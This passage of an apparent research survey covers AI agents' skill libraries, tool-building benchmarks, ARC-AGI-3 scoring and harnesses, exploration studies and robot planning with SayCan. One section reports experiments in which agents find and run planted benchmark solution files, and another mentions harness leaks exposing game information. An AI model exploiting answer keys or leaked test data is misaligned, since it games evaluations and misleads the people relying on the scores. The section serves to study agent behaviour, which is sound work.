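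But the agents also kept their earlier conversations and feedback, so the skills might have contributed little to the improvement. Guan and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 in three of the fields with this history but without permission to write skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.469 with neither history nor skills, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with both.

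Although the averages were equal, skills tended to help on tasks where the answer had to match exactly and to hurt slightly on open-ended questions, where an agent may follow an old procedure too closely. Some of what the agents learned may have been the format that the grader required. On exact-match questions in healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.321 to 0.857 both with and without skills. A compact skill library could still be cheaper, because an agent that keeps its whole history pays for those tokens again at every call.

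GPT-4o saved more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Guan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's library as fragmented and full of notes on single tasks, which the model never merged into general skills. LEGO-Prover's lemmas have the same problem.

### Knowing when a tool is worth making

Part of the trouble may be that models build tools regardless of whether the job is likely to recur. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested this with streams of 60 problems drawn from eight hidden types. The agent can make at most three tools in a session. Each tool covers one type, and every later problem of that type then earns a point. Three of the types make up 85% of the stream, but the agent isn't told this. A sensible policy is to build a tool for a type only when that type comes up a second time.

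The researchers presented the same streams in four ways:

- The model sees coloured balls and writes whether to keep or pass each colour.
- The model sees real numerical problems and claims a type with a simple tool call, without writing code.
- To claim a type, the model must also submit a program. The program's correctness doesn't affect the score, though the model is told to write correct code.
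- The model writes scripts that the harness tests and that it can run again on later problems.

The table gives the share of commitments that each model made the first time it met a type.

| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Code required | Full scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
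| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

When the task used coloured balls, Opus 4.8 wrote that it was "still gathering information", but when the task used scripts, it began one stream by announcing a script for the first problem. It mentioned its budget only when it had one script left. Numerical problems alone didn't cause this change. It appeared in three of the models when they had to write code, and in GPT-5.6 Sol only when the scripts worked.

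Building a tool the first time a problem type appears is more reasonable than the table suggests. Wang and Xu calculate that, for an agent that doesn't know how the types are distributed, waiting for a second appearance earns 37.0 points on average and building at once earns 36.7. On the benchmark's own streams, which always put a rare type among the first three problems, waiting earns 43.0 and building at once earns 34.6. The stronger evidence is that the same model, given the same sequence and budget, stopped waiting once it had to program. Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off and might do better with it on.

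Wang and Xu also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the ball game. Its first-sight commitments fell from 74% to 6%, and stayed low when coins or arrows replaced the balls. The training made no clear difference on numerical problems. They suggest, but haven't tried, having one agent decide when to build a tool and another build it. They also suspect that coding models learn the habit from training on unrelated problems, where a tool made for one problem is never useful for the next.

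The experiments in *Lomekwi*, by a team that includes Wang and Xu, point to the opposite fault: models that fail to build a tool when nobody suggests it. The analysis separates four quantities. *C* is the probability that the agent gets hold of the ingredients for a tool. *R*, which the researchers call recognition, is the probability that it builds the tool once it has them. *E* is the probability that it completes the task once it has built the tool, and *G* the probability that it completes the task without building one. An agent can't build without the ingredients, so it builds with probability *C* × *R* and succeeds by way of the tool with probability *C* × *R* × *E*. Overall success is therefore

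*S* = *CRE* + *G*.

In a made-up example, a small model has *C* = 0.9, *R* = 0.5, *E* = 0.8 and *G* = 0.3, and succeeds 66% of the time. A larger model with the same *C* and *E*, but *R* = 0.1 and *G* = 0.7, succeeds about 77% of the time. It also builds far fewer tools, which *S* alone would not show.

The main experiment is a game with 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door yields a random key and a shard. The right pair of shards makes a machine that produces the key to any door, but the instructions don't mention the machine. With ten doors, collecting every key by luck takes about 29 examinations on average, and opening the doors takes another ten actions. The budget is 47 actions, 20% above that total. Larger models generally won more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5 27B less often than the 4B version, with the drop coming in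 *R*.

A second experiment gave Qwen models a long division and between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names, one of which returned the answer. In the Qwen3.5 family, the chance of finding that tool fell from 29% for the 2B model to 2% for the 27B model, while overall success rose from 46% to 88%. It seems harsh to call this a failure of recognition, because the 27B model solved 157 of 180 problems by hand and nothing told it that trying the tools would be worthwhile. When the prompt added that exactly one tool could solve the problem, the model found it 60% of the time. Qwen3 32B is more worrying because it solved none of its problems by hand and still hardly tried the tools. The same hint raised its rate of finding the right tool from 6% to 85%.

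The models in these two studies build tools too readily in one setting and too rarely in the other, plausibly because they take whichever route the prompt makes most obvious. ALLOCBENCH's last framing gives them tools for writing scripts, while *Lomekwi*'s vault gives them doors to search. Both environments are artificial and come from nearly the same small team, so other groups need to test this on real work.

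### Practice, feedback and training

Models make much better tools when they can run what they have written. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description of what a set of tools should do, but did not specify the functions or their arguments, so each model had to design the interface and write a working server. The same agent, running on Qwen3-14B, then tried to complete tasks with each model's tools. It completed 37.2% of tasks with tools that GPT-5.1 wrote in one pass, and 60.4% when GPT-5.1 could run and repair them for up to ten steps. With Gemini 3 Flash's tools, the success rate rose from 10.3% to 58.1%, largely because only 14% of its one-pass servers ran at all, compared with 97.7% after repair.

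The repaired tools were still far from reliable. GPT-5.1's tools scored only 0.246 out of 1 on strict unit tests, which include unusual and invalid inputs. Tools that work on the current task but fail on such inputs are poor candidates for reuse.

Training can improve the tools a model makes. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B with a reinforcement learning method called SMITH. In half of the training tasks, the model writes a tool from four solved examples. Most of its reward is the share of 16 hidden questions that a recent copy of the model answers correctly by calling the tool. The examples are easy and the hidden questions are hard, so a tool that only fits the examples gets little reward. In the other half of the tasks, the model answers questions using tools, but sees only a short description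 of each tool's arguments.

On ten kinds of puzzle that were absent from training, the trained model scored 79.9%. Without training, the same model scored 55.7% by reasoning in words, 58.3% with LATM's method, 76.5% with CRAFT's and 55.9% with TroVE's. CRAFT's result suggests that a well-organised library produces much of the improvement without any training. These comparisons are also sensitive to grading, since TroVE's score was 40.6% until the researchers fixed errors in how they graded it.

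SMITH's tools also worked for other models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, did slightly better on the unseen puzzles with the small model's tools than with its own, by 74.5% to 71.9%. On questions about very large tables the difference was much larger, 38.8% to 0.7%. Once a tool existed, the trained 4B model used about 100 tokens of output per answer, compared with 3,206 for reasoning in words, but the training also takes computation. As with LATM, the experiment supplied plenty of problems of each type, and the model never had to judge whether a tool was worth making.

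Written skills can also help an agent do better than it would without any, if the agent that writes them has enough evidence. In Huang, Nama and Alzubi's *EvoSkill v2* (2026), one agent attempts each training task three times, and a second agent reads the logs and rewrites the first agent's skills. The second agent has a command line and works in one long session, so it can test an explanation before recording the lesson and undo edits that made things worse. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in both roles, and with the skill writer shown the correct workbooks for the training tasks, the skills raised the number of successes on unseen spreadsheet tasks from 81 to 126 out of 312 attempts. When the skill writer learned only whether each training attempt had passed, there were 105 successes, about the same as the 107 with SkillOpt, a rival method that revises skills through separate model calls.

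In a customer-service test for a bank, writing its own skills raised Claude Haiku 5.5's successes from 26 to 46 in 93 attempts when it had the training answers, and to 33 when it didn't. *SkillsBench*, by contrast, found no gain from self-written skills. Haiku probably improved because it learned from repeated attempts at closely related tasks, and a grader showed which attempts had worked.

Some of the learning didn't carry over to new tasks. After two rounds on the spreadsheet tasks, the number of training tasks that the agent passed on all three attempts rose from 10 to 36 out of 57. On a separate set of 57 tasks that the skill writer never saw, it rose from 5 to 10. Running the skill writer on the 126 successes cost $12.84, not counting the cost of the attempts it learned from. Whether a gain of 14 percentage points is worth the expense depends on how many more spreadsheet tasks the agent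 will be given.

*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that makes tools to help it within a single job. The agent starts with only a command line and is prompted to consider, as it works, whether making a tool would help. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it repaired 75.4% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6% for the plain agent it builds on. It makes new tools for each fault, so it keeps no library and doesn't reuse tools from one fault to the next.

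GPT-6 Astra has written programs for itself while playing unfamiliar games. The crafting helper that the Gemini agents shared in Minecraft has a much better record of reuse than any lemma in LEGO-Prover's library. But the Minecraft agents had instructions to build reusable tools and constantly needed to craft things, so they hardly had to work out that the helper was worth keeping.

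## Can agents work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

Minecraft is a poor test of exploration because models' training data covers the game so well, and Voyager struggled when researchers changed the recipes. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched by ARC Prize on 25 March 2026, tries to avoid this problem with 135 new, handmade video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the objects are, what the controls do and what counts as winning.

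Frontier models scored below 1% at the launch, and one scored 100% in November. Much of the rise came from better models, but a large part came from harnesses that let the models keep their earlier reasoning.

### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so there is no time pressure. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

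In a public game called ft09, the screen shows coloured tiles, some of which carry a small pattern. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Nobody tells the player this. A player might sensibly start by clicking a plain tile to see whether it changes, then try the same on a patterned one.

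ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other 55 for its competition. Testing commercial models carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the developers' servers. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different rules, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

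Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the published records of play that the average tester scored 48%.

### How the scoring works

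The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each level, the baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An agent that finishes the level in *a* actions scores

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think or run code for as long as its harness allows without lowering its score.

Suppose the baseline for a level of ft09 is 20 actions (an invented figure) and an agent takes 25, using a few of them to find out what a click does. The ratio of baseline to actions is 0.8, and the score is 0.8², or 64%. At 40 actions the score would be 25%, and at 100 it would be 4%. That is about the lowest score for a finished level, because the harness stops the agent at five times the human median. An agent that took 16 actions would have a ratio of 1.25, which the formula caps at 1.15 and squares to give 132%.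 This contradicts the text of the report, which gives the maximum as 115%.

The levels of a game count in proportion to their number. In a game with five levels, the weights 1 to 5 add up to 15. An agent that scores 64%, 100% and 25% on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth gets

(1 × 0.64 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 22.6%

for the game. There is also a cap, which stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. With three levels finished, the game score can't exceed 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

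Squaring the ratio gives low scores to agents that search blindly. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning system learned which actions changed the picture and tried as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58%. An agent that finished every level of every game but always took twice as many actions as people would score only 25%. An agent can score 100% even if it takes more actions than people on some levels, because levels in the same game where it takes fewer can make up for them.

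### From under 1% to 100%

These are official scores on the hidden games.

| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official, no tools |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official, earlier reasoning discarded |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official, no provider-specific settings |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
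| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two harnesses named in the table. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the July and November scores with dates but doesn't name a harness. The GPT-6.2 entry relies on Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on that year's competition.

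Other companies caught up during the autumn. ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, again without a harness. Several other new models scored far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model 5.81%, Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42% and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview 0.17%. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, although it had solved 96.5% of ARC-AGI-1, an older set of static puzzles on similar coloured grids. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently not enough when the agent has to produce the examples itself.

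### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. Staff wrote out the right strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how to use it. The game cd82 asks the player to reproduce a picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another action pour the paint. It never combined the two by turning the container to the right side before dipping it, and it scored zero.

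A second failure was mistaking the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as a version of the arcade game Breakout. It used its actions to test ideas from Breakout and also scored zero.

Opus 4.7 also finished the first level of ka59, in 37 actions, while acting on the false theory that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on each target to "fill" it and finished the game with a score of 2.04%. The early success did harm because it gave the model a reason to trust a false theory.

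Opus tended to commit to a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to another. In ar25, a game of mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5's default run returned no reasoning, so this part of the analysis comes from a separate run designed to draw out explanations.

The harness may have caused some of GPT-5.5's drifting, because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to form its theory of the game again before the next one.

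### Letting the model keep its reasoning

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified this problem in the official tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 grids fit within that limit, and a long game can easily take more moves.

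OpenAI researchers built a version of the harness that kept the model's reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens. It thought less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* lists the 38.3% beside Opus 5's 30.2%. The scores aren't comparable, because the first is from the easier public games and the second from the hidden ones. In a response included in the article, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost, but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from both of its harnesses.

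### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. It is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
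| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter but a large one with the Standard harness, although Astra did better there with reasoning set to "none" than to "low". ARC Prize does not explain why. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $18,800, or about $340 a game, compared with about $26,100 for the best Standard run. Human testers cost roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

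Astra wrote the notes it carried forward in a compact notation that it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, which has mechanisms of adjustable length, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 identify mechanisms by colour, and the rest gives the order of the changes. Other notes matched controls to their coordinates, or recorded the turn, the player's position and the direction it faced. Earlier models had kept similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and denser. Such notes preserve plans that would otherwise be lost with the model's reasoning. But Astra did much worse with notes alone, so they must have left out a good deal that it needed.

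Astra also learned the games in fewer actions than people did. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who finished the level, which makes it harder to beat. But ARC Prize paid its testers a bonus for each game they solved, however many actions they took, so they had little reason to think for long before acting. The comparison counts only actions, so it doesn't show that Astra needed less time, computation or money.

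ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. Astra wrote parsers for the grid, models of the game's rules, search programs and planners. For tu93, a maze with guards, it started with `maze_solver.py`, then added `combat_solver.py` for fighting and `patrol_solver.py` for guards that move. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, checked the agent's world model, its internal account of how the game responds to actions, by comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad, so their results aren't comparable with those from PRO-LONG.

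### How much came from the model and how much from the harness?

OpenAI's models scored 7.78% in July and 62.7% in September, in two harnesses that both carried notes forward but no private reasoning. Changing only the harness, with Astra kept at maximum effort, added another 36 points. The two gains depend on each other, so the final score can't be divided in those proportions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the July model, reached only 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning, and that was on the easier games. It would therefore have scored far below 100% with the same help.

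The Provider Adapter also gives the model only modest help. It keeps the model's own work, which would otherwise be discarded, and offers no advice about how to play. Arguably, the 99.9% figure is the better measure of how well Astra explores, and the 62.7% figure measures how well it explores while relying on its own notes.

Some harnesses supply a strategy. The one in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) instructs the agent to reduce each grid to the few facts that matter, write a program that predicts the effect of an action, and correct the program whenever a prediction is wrong. Once the program is reliable, the agent can use it to search for a solution without making moves in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this harness and 13.3% with the official one.

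*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports an even larger contrast. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the hidden games. On the public games, it scored 58.12% and finished 15 of 25, using a harness that had it write a Python model of the game and test that model against everything it had observed. The researchers had to close several leaks in earlier versions of the harness, because a coding agent with broad access to a computer can come across information about the games.

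Later harnesses needed less instruction. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a simple harness that keeps the whole history in a file, and reports up to 97.4% on the public games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5, in a harness built on PRO-LONG's design, finished every level of 25 games with basic file and command tools and wrote 734 scripts in the process.

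An explicit program isn't essential, though. The prompt in *VISTA* (2026) instructs the agent to use as few actions as possible, keep a short written model of the game, and state what it expects before each move. NVIDIA followed that design for its agent AVO, which scored 100% with Opus 5, according to Strands Agents. In each of these harnesses, the agent keeps an account of the rules and compares it with what happens. But their builders could study the public games, so the results are weaker evidence than scores on hidden games would be.

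A harness that helps an agent in one game may not help it in another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. One of these harnesses, made at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with and without it.

### Could practice on similar games explain the scores?

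Because the games are hidden, a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it could still have practised on thousands of other games in the same style. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, where a developer can generate puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the correct solutions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the right colours for the numbers in a puzzle although the prompt never gave the colour code, so its training had evidently included data from the benchmark.

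A model that had practised on similar games would still have to discover each game's rules, but it would know what sort of rules to expect. For example, it might have learned that later levels build on what players learn in the first. People also bring expectations from other video games, so some practice doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does limit what we can infer from the scores about completely different environments.

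ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't discuss the model's training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much practice of this kind contributed. The competition shows how far a specially prepared system can get. Its entries must be open source, and the winning solutions can run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%. The team's prize-winning entry in June used a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that wrote and ran Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-built tools made that model play worse. Another prize winner warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

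A better test of practice would put the same models in unfamiliar environments that look nothing like a coloured grid. The available experiments outside these games use older models and measure something slightly different.

### Agents that ignore the answer in front of them

In ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to explore because it has no other source of information. An agent with an ordinary task can limit its search to what it expects to need. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents would use something they hadn't been looking for. The study used three existing benchmarks and left a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it.

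For command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and software faults in SWE-bench Verified, the researchers put the solution in a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and calendars, they added a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent then opened it, ran it or otherwise referred to it in a command.

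| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used or opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A that the researchers had trained on terminal tasks. Engländer and colleagues say these agents lack "environmental curiosity", by which they mean recognising and investigating relevant but unexpected observations.

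More reasoning made the agent more likely to use the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did so in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. On SWE-bench Verified, giving the agent a dedicated file-editing tool improved its success rate in most comparisons but made it less likely to open a solution it had seen. The researchers suspect this is because an agent with an editor goes straight to editing.

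Telling agents to investigate every file, instead of giving them a basic prompt, raised their use of planted solutions on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. Exploring also helped when no solution was planted, as the same instruction raised the success rate on the original tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%.

### Did using the answer look like cheating?

There is little evidence that the agents noticed the solution and left it alone because copying it seemed dishonest. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify what each agent wrote in the three turns after seeing the solution, and checked 50 of the classifications by hand. No agent said that it suspected a trap. Depending on the model and benchmark, agents expressed a preference for solving the task themselves in 0.2% to 4.9% of the runs where they ignored the solution. Usually they didn't mention the solution at all. On AppWorld, the GLM-4.7 agent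 didn't mention it in 99.6% of such runs.

However, the classification had no separate category for cheating. In 44.6% of the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution, it mentioned the solution but took no action. In some of those runs, it may have avoided the solution because using it would be cheating, without writing down that reason.

Renaming the file gives better evidence that worry about cheating wasn't holding the agent back, since an innocent name should have reduced that worry. When the file was called `solution.sh`, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. When the researchers called it `README.md`, a name that agents open routinely and that gives no hint of an answer key, the figure was 37.5%. A message that asked the agent to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, but didn't give it permission to copy, raised the rate to 53%.

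Inattention therefore explains the Terminal-Bench results better than honesty does, at least for gpt-oss-120b. The case is weaker for AppWorld, where the help text made clear that the command would reveal the answer. The agent ran the solution file in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs when instructed to in the prompt, but that fits both explanations, because the instruction draws attention to the file and also removes doubt about whether using it is honest. An experiment could separate the two explanations better by planting something useful and plainly legitimate, such as a colleague's note about a fault in one of the tools. It should also include the models from autumn 2026, which may behave quite differently.

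### Exploring before the task arrives

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents into three text environments (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task except to find out as much as possible in up to 100 steps. Each environment had a list of checkpoints, such as places to reach or objects to find. Exploration coverage is the share of these checkpoints that an agent reached, so an agent that reached 12 of 40 would score 30%.

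Small open models averaged between 22% and 31% coverage, often because they stopped early or got stuck in loops. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5%. Training the small models to complete tasks made them worse at exploring. Qwen3-4B's coverage, for example, fell from 28.5% to 18.8%, presumably because the training didn't reward finding out anything the task didn't need.

To measure whether exploring was useful, Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's summary to the same agent, an untrained Qwen3-4B, to use in carrying out tasks. Opus 4.5's summaries raised the agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while the agent's own summaries lowered it by 2.2 points. A poor summary can be worse than none, since the agent may rely on it instead of looking at the environment again.

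The researchers then trained models on five task runs for every exploration run, using coverage as the reward for exploring. With this training, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. Letting it explore before each task raised its success rate to 79.5%, while the model trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. The improvement is small for the extra steps it takes, but with the mixed training, the share of repeated actions in failed runs also fell from 63.4% to 24.9%.

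Coverage measures where an agent has been, but not what it has learned there. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Task2Quiz, in which agents attempt tasks in 30 text games and then answer 1,967 questions about the rooms, doors, keys and objects. GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of the tasks and answered 50.2% of the questions correctly. It did best on where things were (62.5%) and worst on hidden properties (35.9%), such as whether a box was locked, which an agent usually has to find out by trying to open it.

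Qwen3-32B completed only 34.4% of the tasks but answered 58.6% of the questions correctly, more than GPT-5.1. The score covers all the questions, including those the test counts as unanswerable because the agent never had the chance to observe the fact. An agent that has seen less may therefore score higher because "I can't know" is the right response to more of its questions, so Qwen3-32B's higher score doesn't establish that it had a better map of the environment. The quiz is more useful for comparing kinds of question than for ranking agents that explored different amounts.

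### What games with fixed rules leave out

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so an agent can learn what a button does from one careful test. Many real environments are less reliable. If a button on a website works 70% of the time, the chance that it works five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so an agent could easily conclude that it always works. The chance of seeing only successes doesn't fall below 5% until the ninth try. A score that rewards taking fewer actions discourages this kind of repetition. That is sensible in a game without randomness, but agents need repeated tests when the same action can have different effects.

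Mistakes also do little harm in these games. A wrong move loses a few points, and some games have an undo button. An agent exploring an unfamiliar payroll system can't press "submit" just to find out what happens. It needs to judge which experiments are safe before it knows how the system works, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure that judgement.

The player has to infer the goal of each game, but the designer fixed that goal in advance, and the end of a level confirms that the player has reached it. An agent asked to make a company's website easier to use gets no such confirmation. It has to decide what would count as an improvement, and the people who gave it the job may disagree.

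## How well do language models direct robots?

A robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. Its camera shows only part of the room, and one object often hides another. Its commands don't always work either. For example, the gripper misses if the cup is two centimetres from where the software located it. The world also keeps moving while the model computes. A ten-second delay matters little in a chatbot's reply, but a walking robot that waits that long for its next command in the middle of a step will fall over.

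Agents in Minecraft and abstract puzzle games avoid most of the difficulties of directing robots, because software reports the state of the game accurately and carries out each command. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a general-purpose agent for virtual 3D worlds. These worlds fall between such games and the physical world, because the agent has to find its way around a scene but its mistakes don't damage anything real.

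By late 2026, language models could direct robots through many simple tasks, but their success varied widely by task. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, every model could walk a simulated humanoid across a room, but none could reliably load a dishwasher.

### SayCan: useful and feasible

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help to a robot that doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by restricting the model to a fixed list of skills that their robot had already learned, such as "find a sponge". Their system, SayCan, gives each skill π the score

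*p*(ℓ | *i*) × *p*(*c* | *s*, ℓ)

where ℓ is the skill's short description, *i* the user's instruction, *s* the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and *c* the event that the skill succeeds. The first factor measures usefulness. It is the probability that the language model, Google's PaLM-540B, would write that description as the next step of its answer.

The second factor, feasibility, comes from a value function, a separate network that Ahn and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. In training, a skill received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so a network that predicts the reward from the camera image also estimates the chance of success.

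Suppose a user has spilled a drink and the robot has no sponge in view. With three skills and invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Useful | Feasible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Go to the bin | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up the sponge, and the value function alone would send the robot to the bin, but "find a sponge" has the highest product of the two scores. The software runs that skill, adds its description to the prompt and scores every skill again. With a sponge now in front of the camera, the feasibility of picking it up might rise to 0.85, which would make that skill the likely next choice. The cycle ends when "done" gets the highest score.

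Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions on a one-armed mobile robot. For each instruction, three people judged by majority vote whether the chosen steps were right and whether the robot completed the task. The robot had learned its skills in a mock kitchen, so the real office kitchen was new to it, though the layout was the same.

| Instructions | Mock kitchen: plan | Mock kitchen: execution | Real kitchen: plan | Real kitchen: execution |
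|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill (15) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Dependent on the current state (11) | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Long tasks (15) | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

When the robot moved to the real kitchen, its planning success rate fell by only 3 percentage points but its execution success rate fell by 14, so the choice of steps carried over to a new room much better than the movements did. The gap between planning and execution was even wider for the 21 requests that involved drawers, where every plan was correct but the robot carried out only a third of them.

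Removing the feasibility score cut planning success in the mock kitchen from 84% to 67%, and from 64% to 18% on instructions that depended on the current state. Of the errors the full system still made, Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% to the language model and 35% to the value functions. On long tasks the language model often stopped early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects.

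### Inner Monologue: noticing a failed action

SayCan added each skill to the prompt as a completed step whether or not it had worked. If the gripper missed the sponge, the prompt still listed "pick up the sponge" as completed, and the language model would tend to move on to delivering it. The value function used a new camera image and might lower the score of the delivery, but the language model received no information about the miss.

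*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) closed this gap by adding short reports to the prompt while the robot worked. A success detector reports whether the last skill succeeded. A scene description lists the objects in view or, in one version, the parts of the goal that the robot has achieved. The model can also generate questions for a person to answer.

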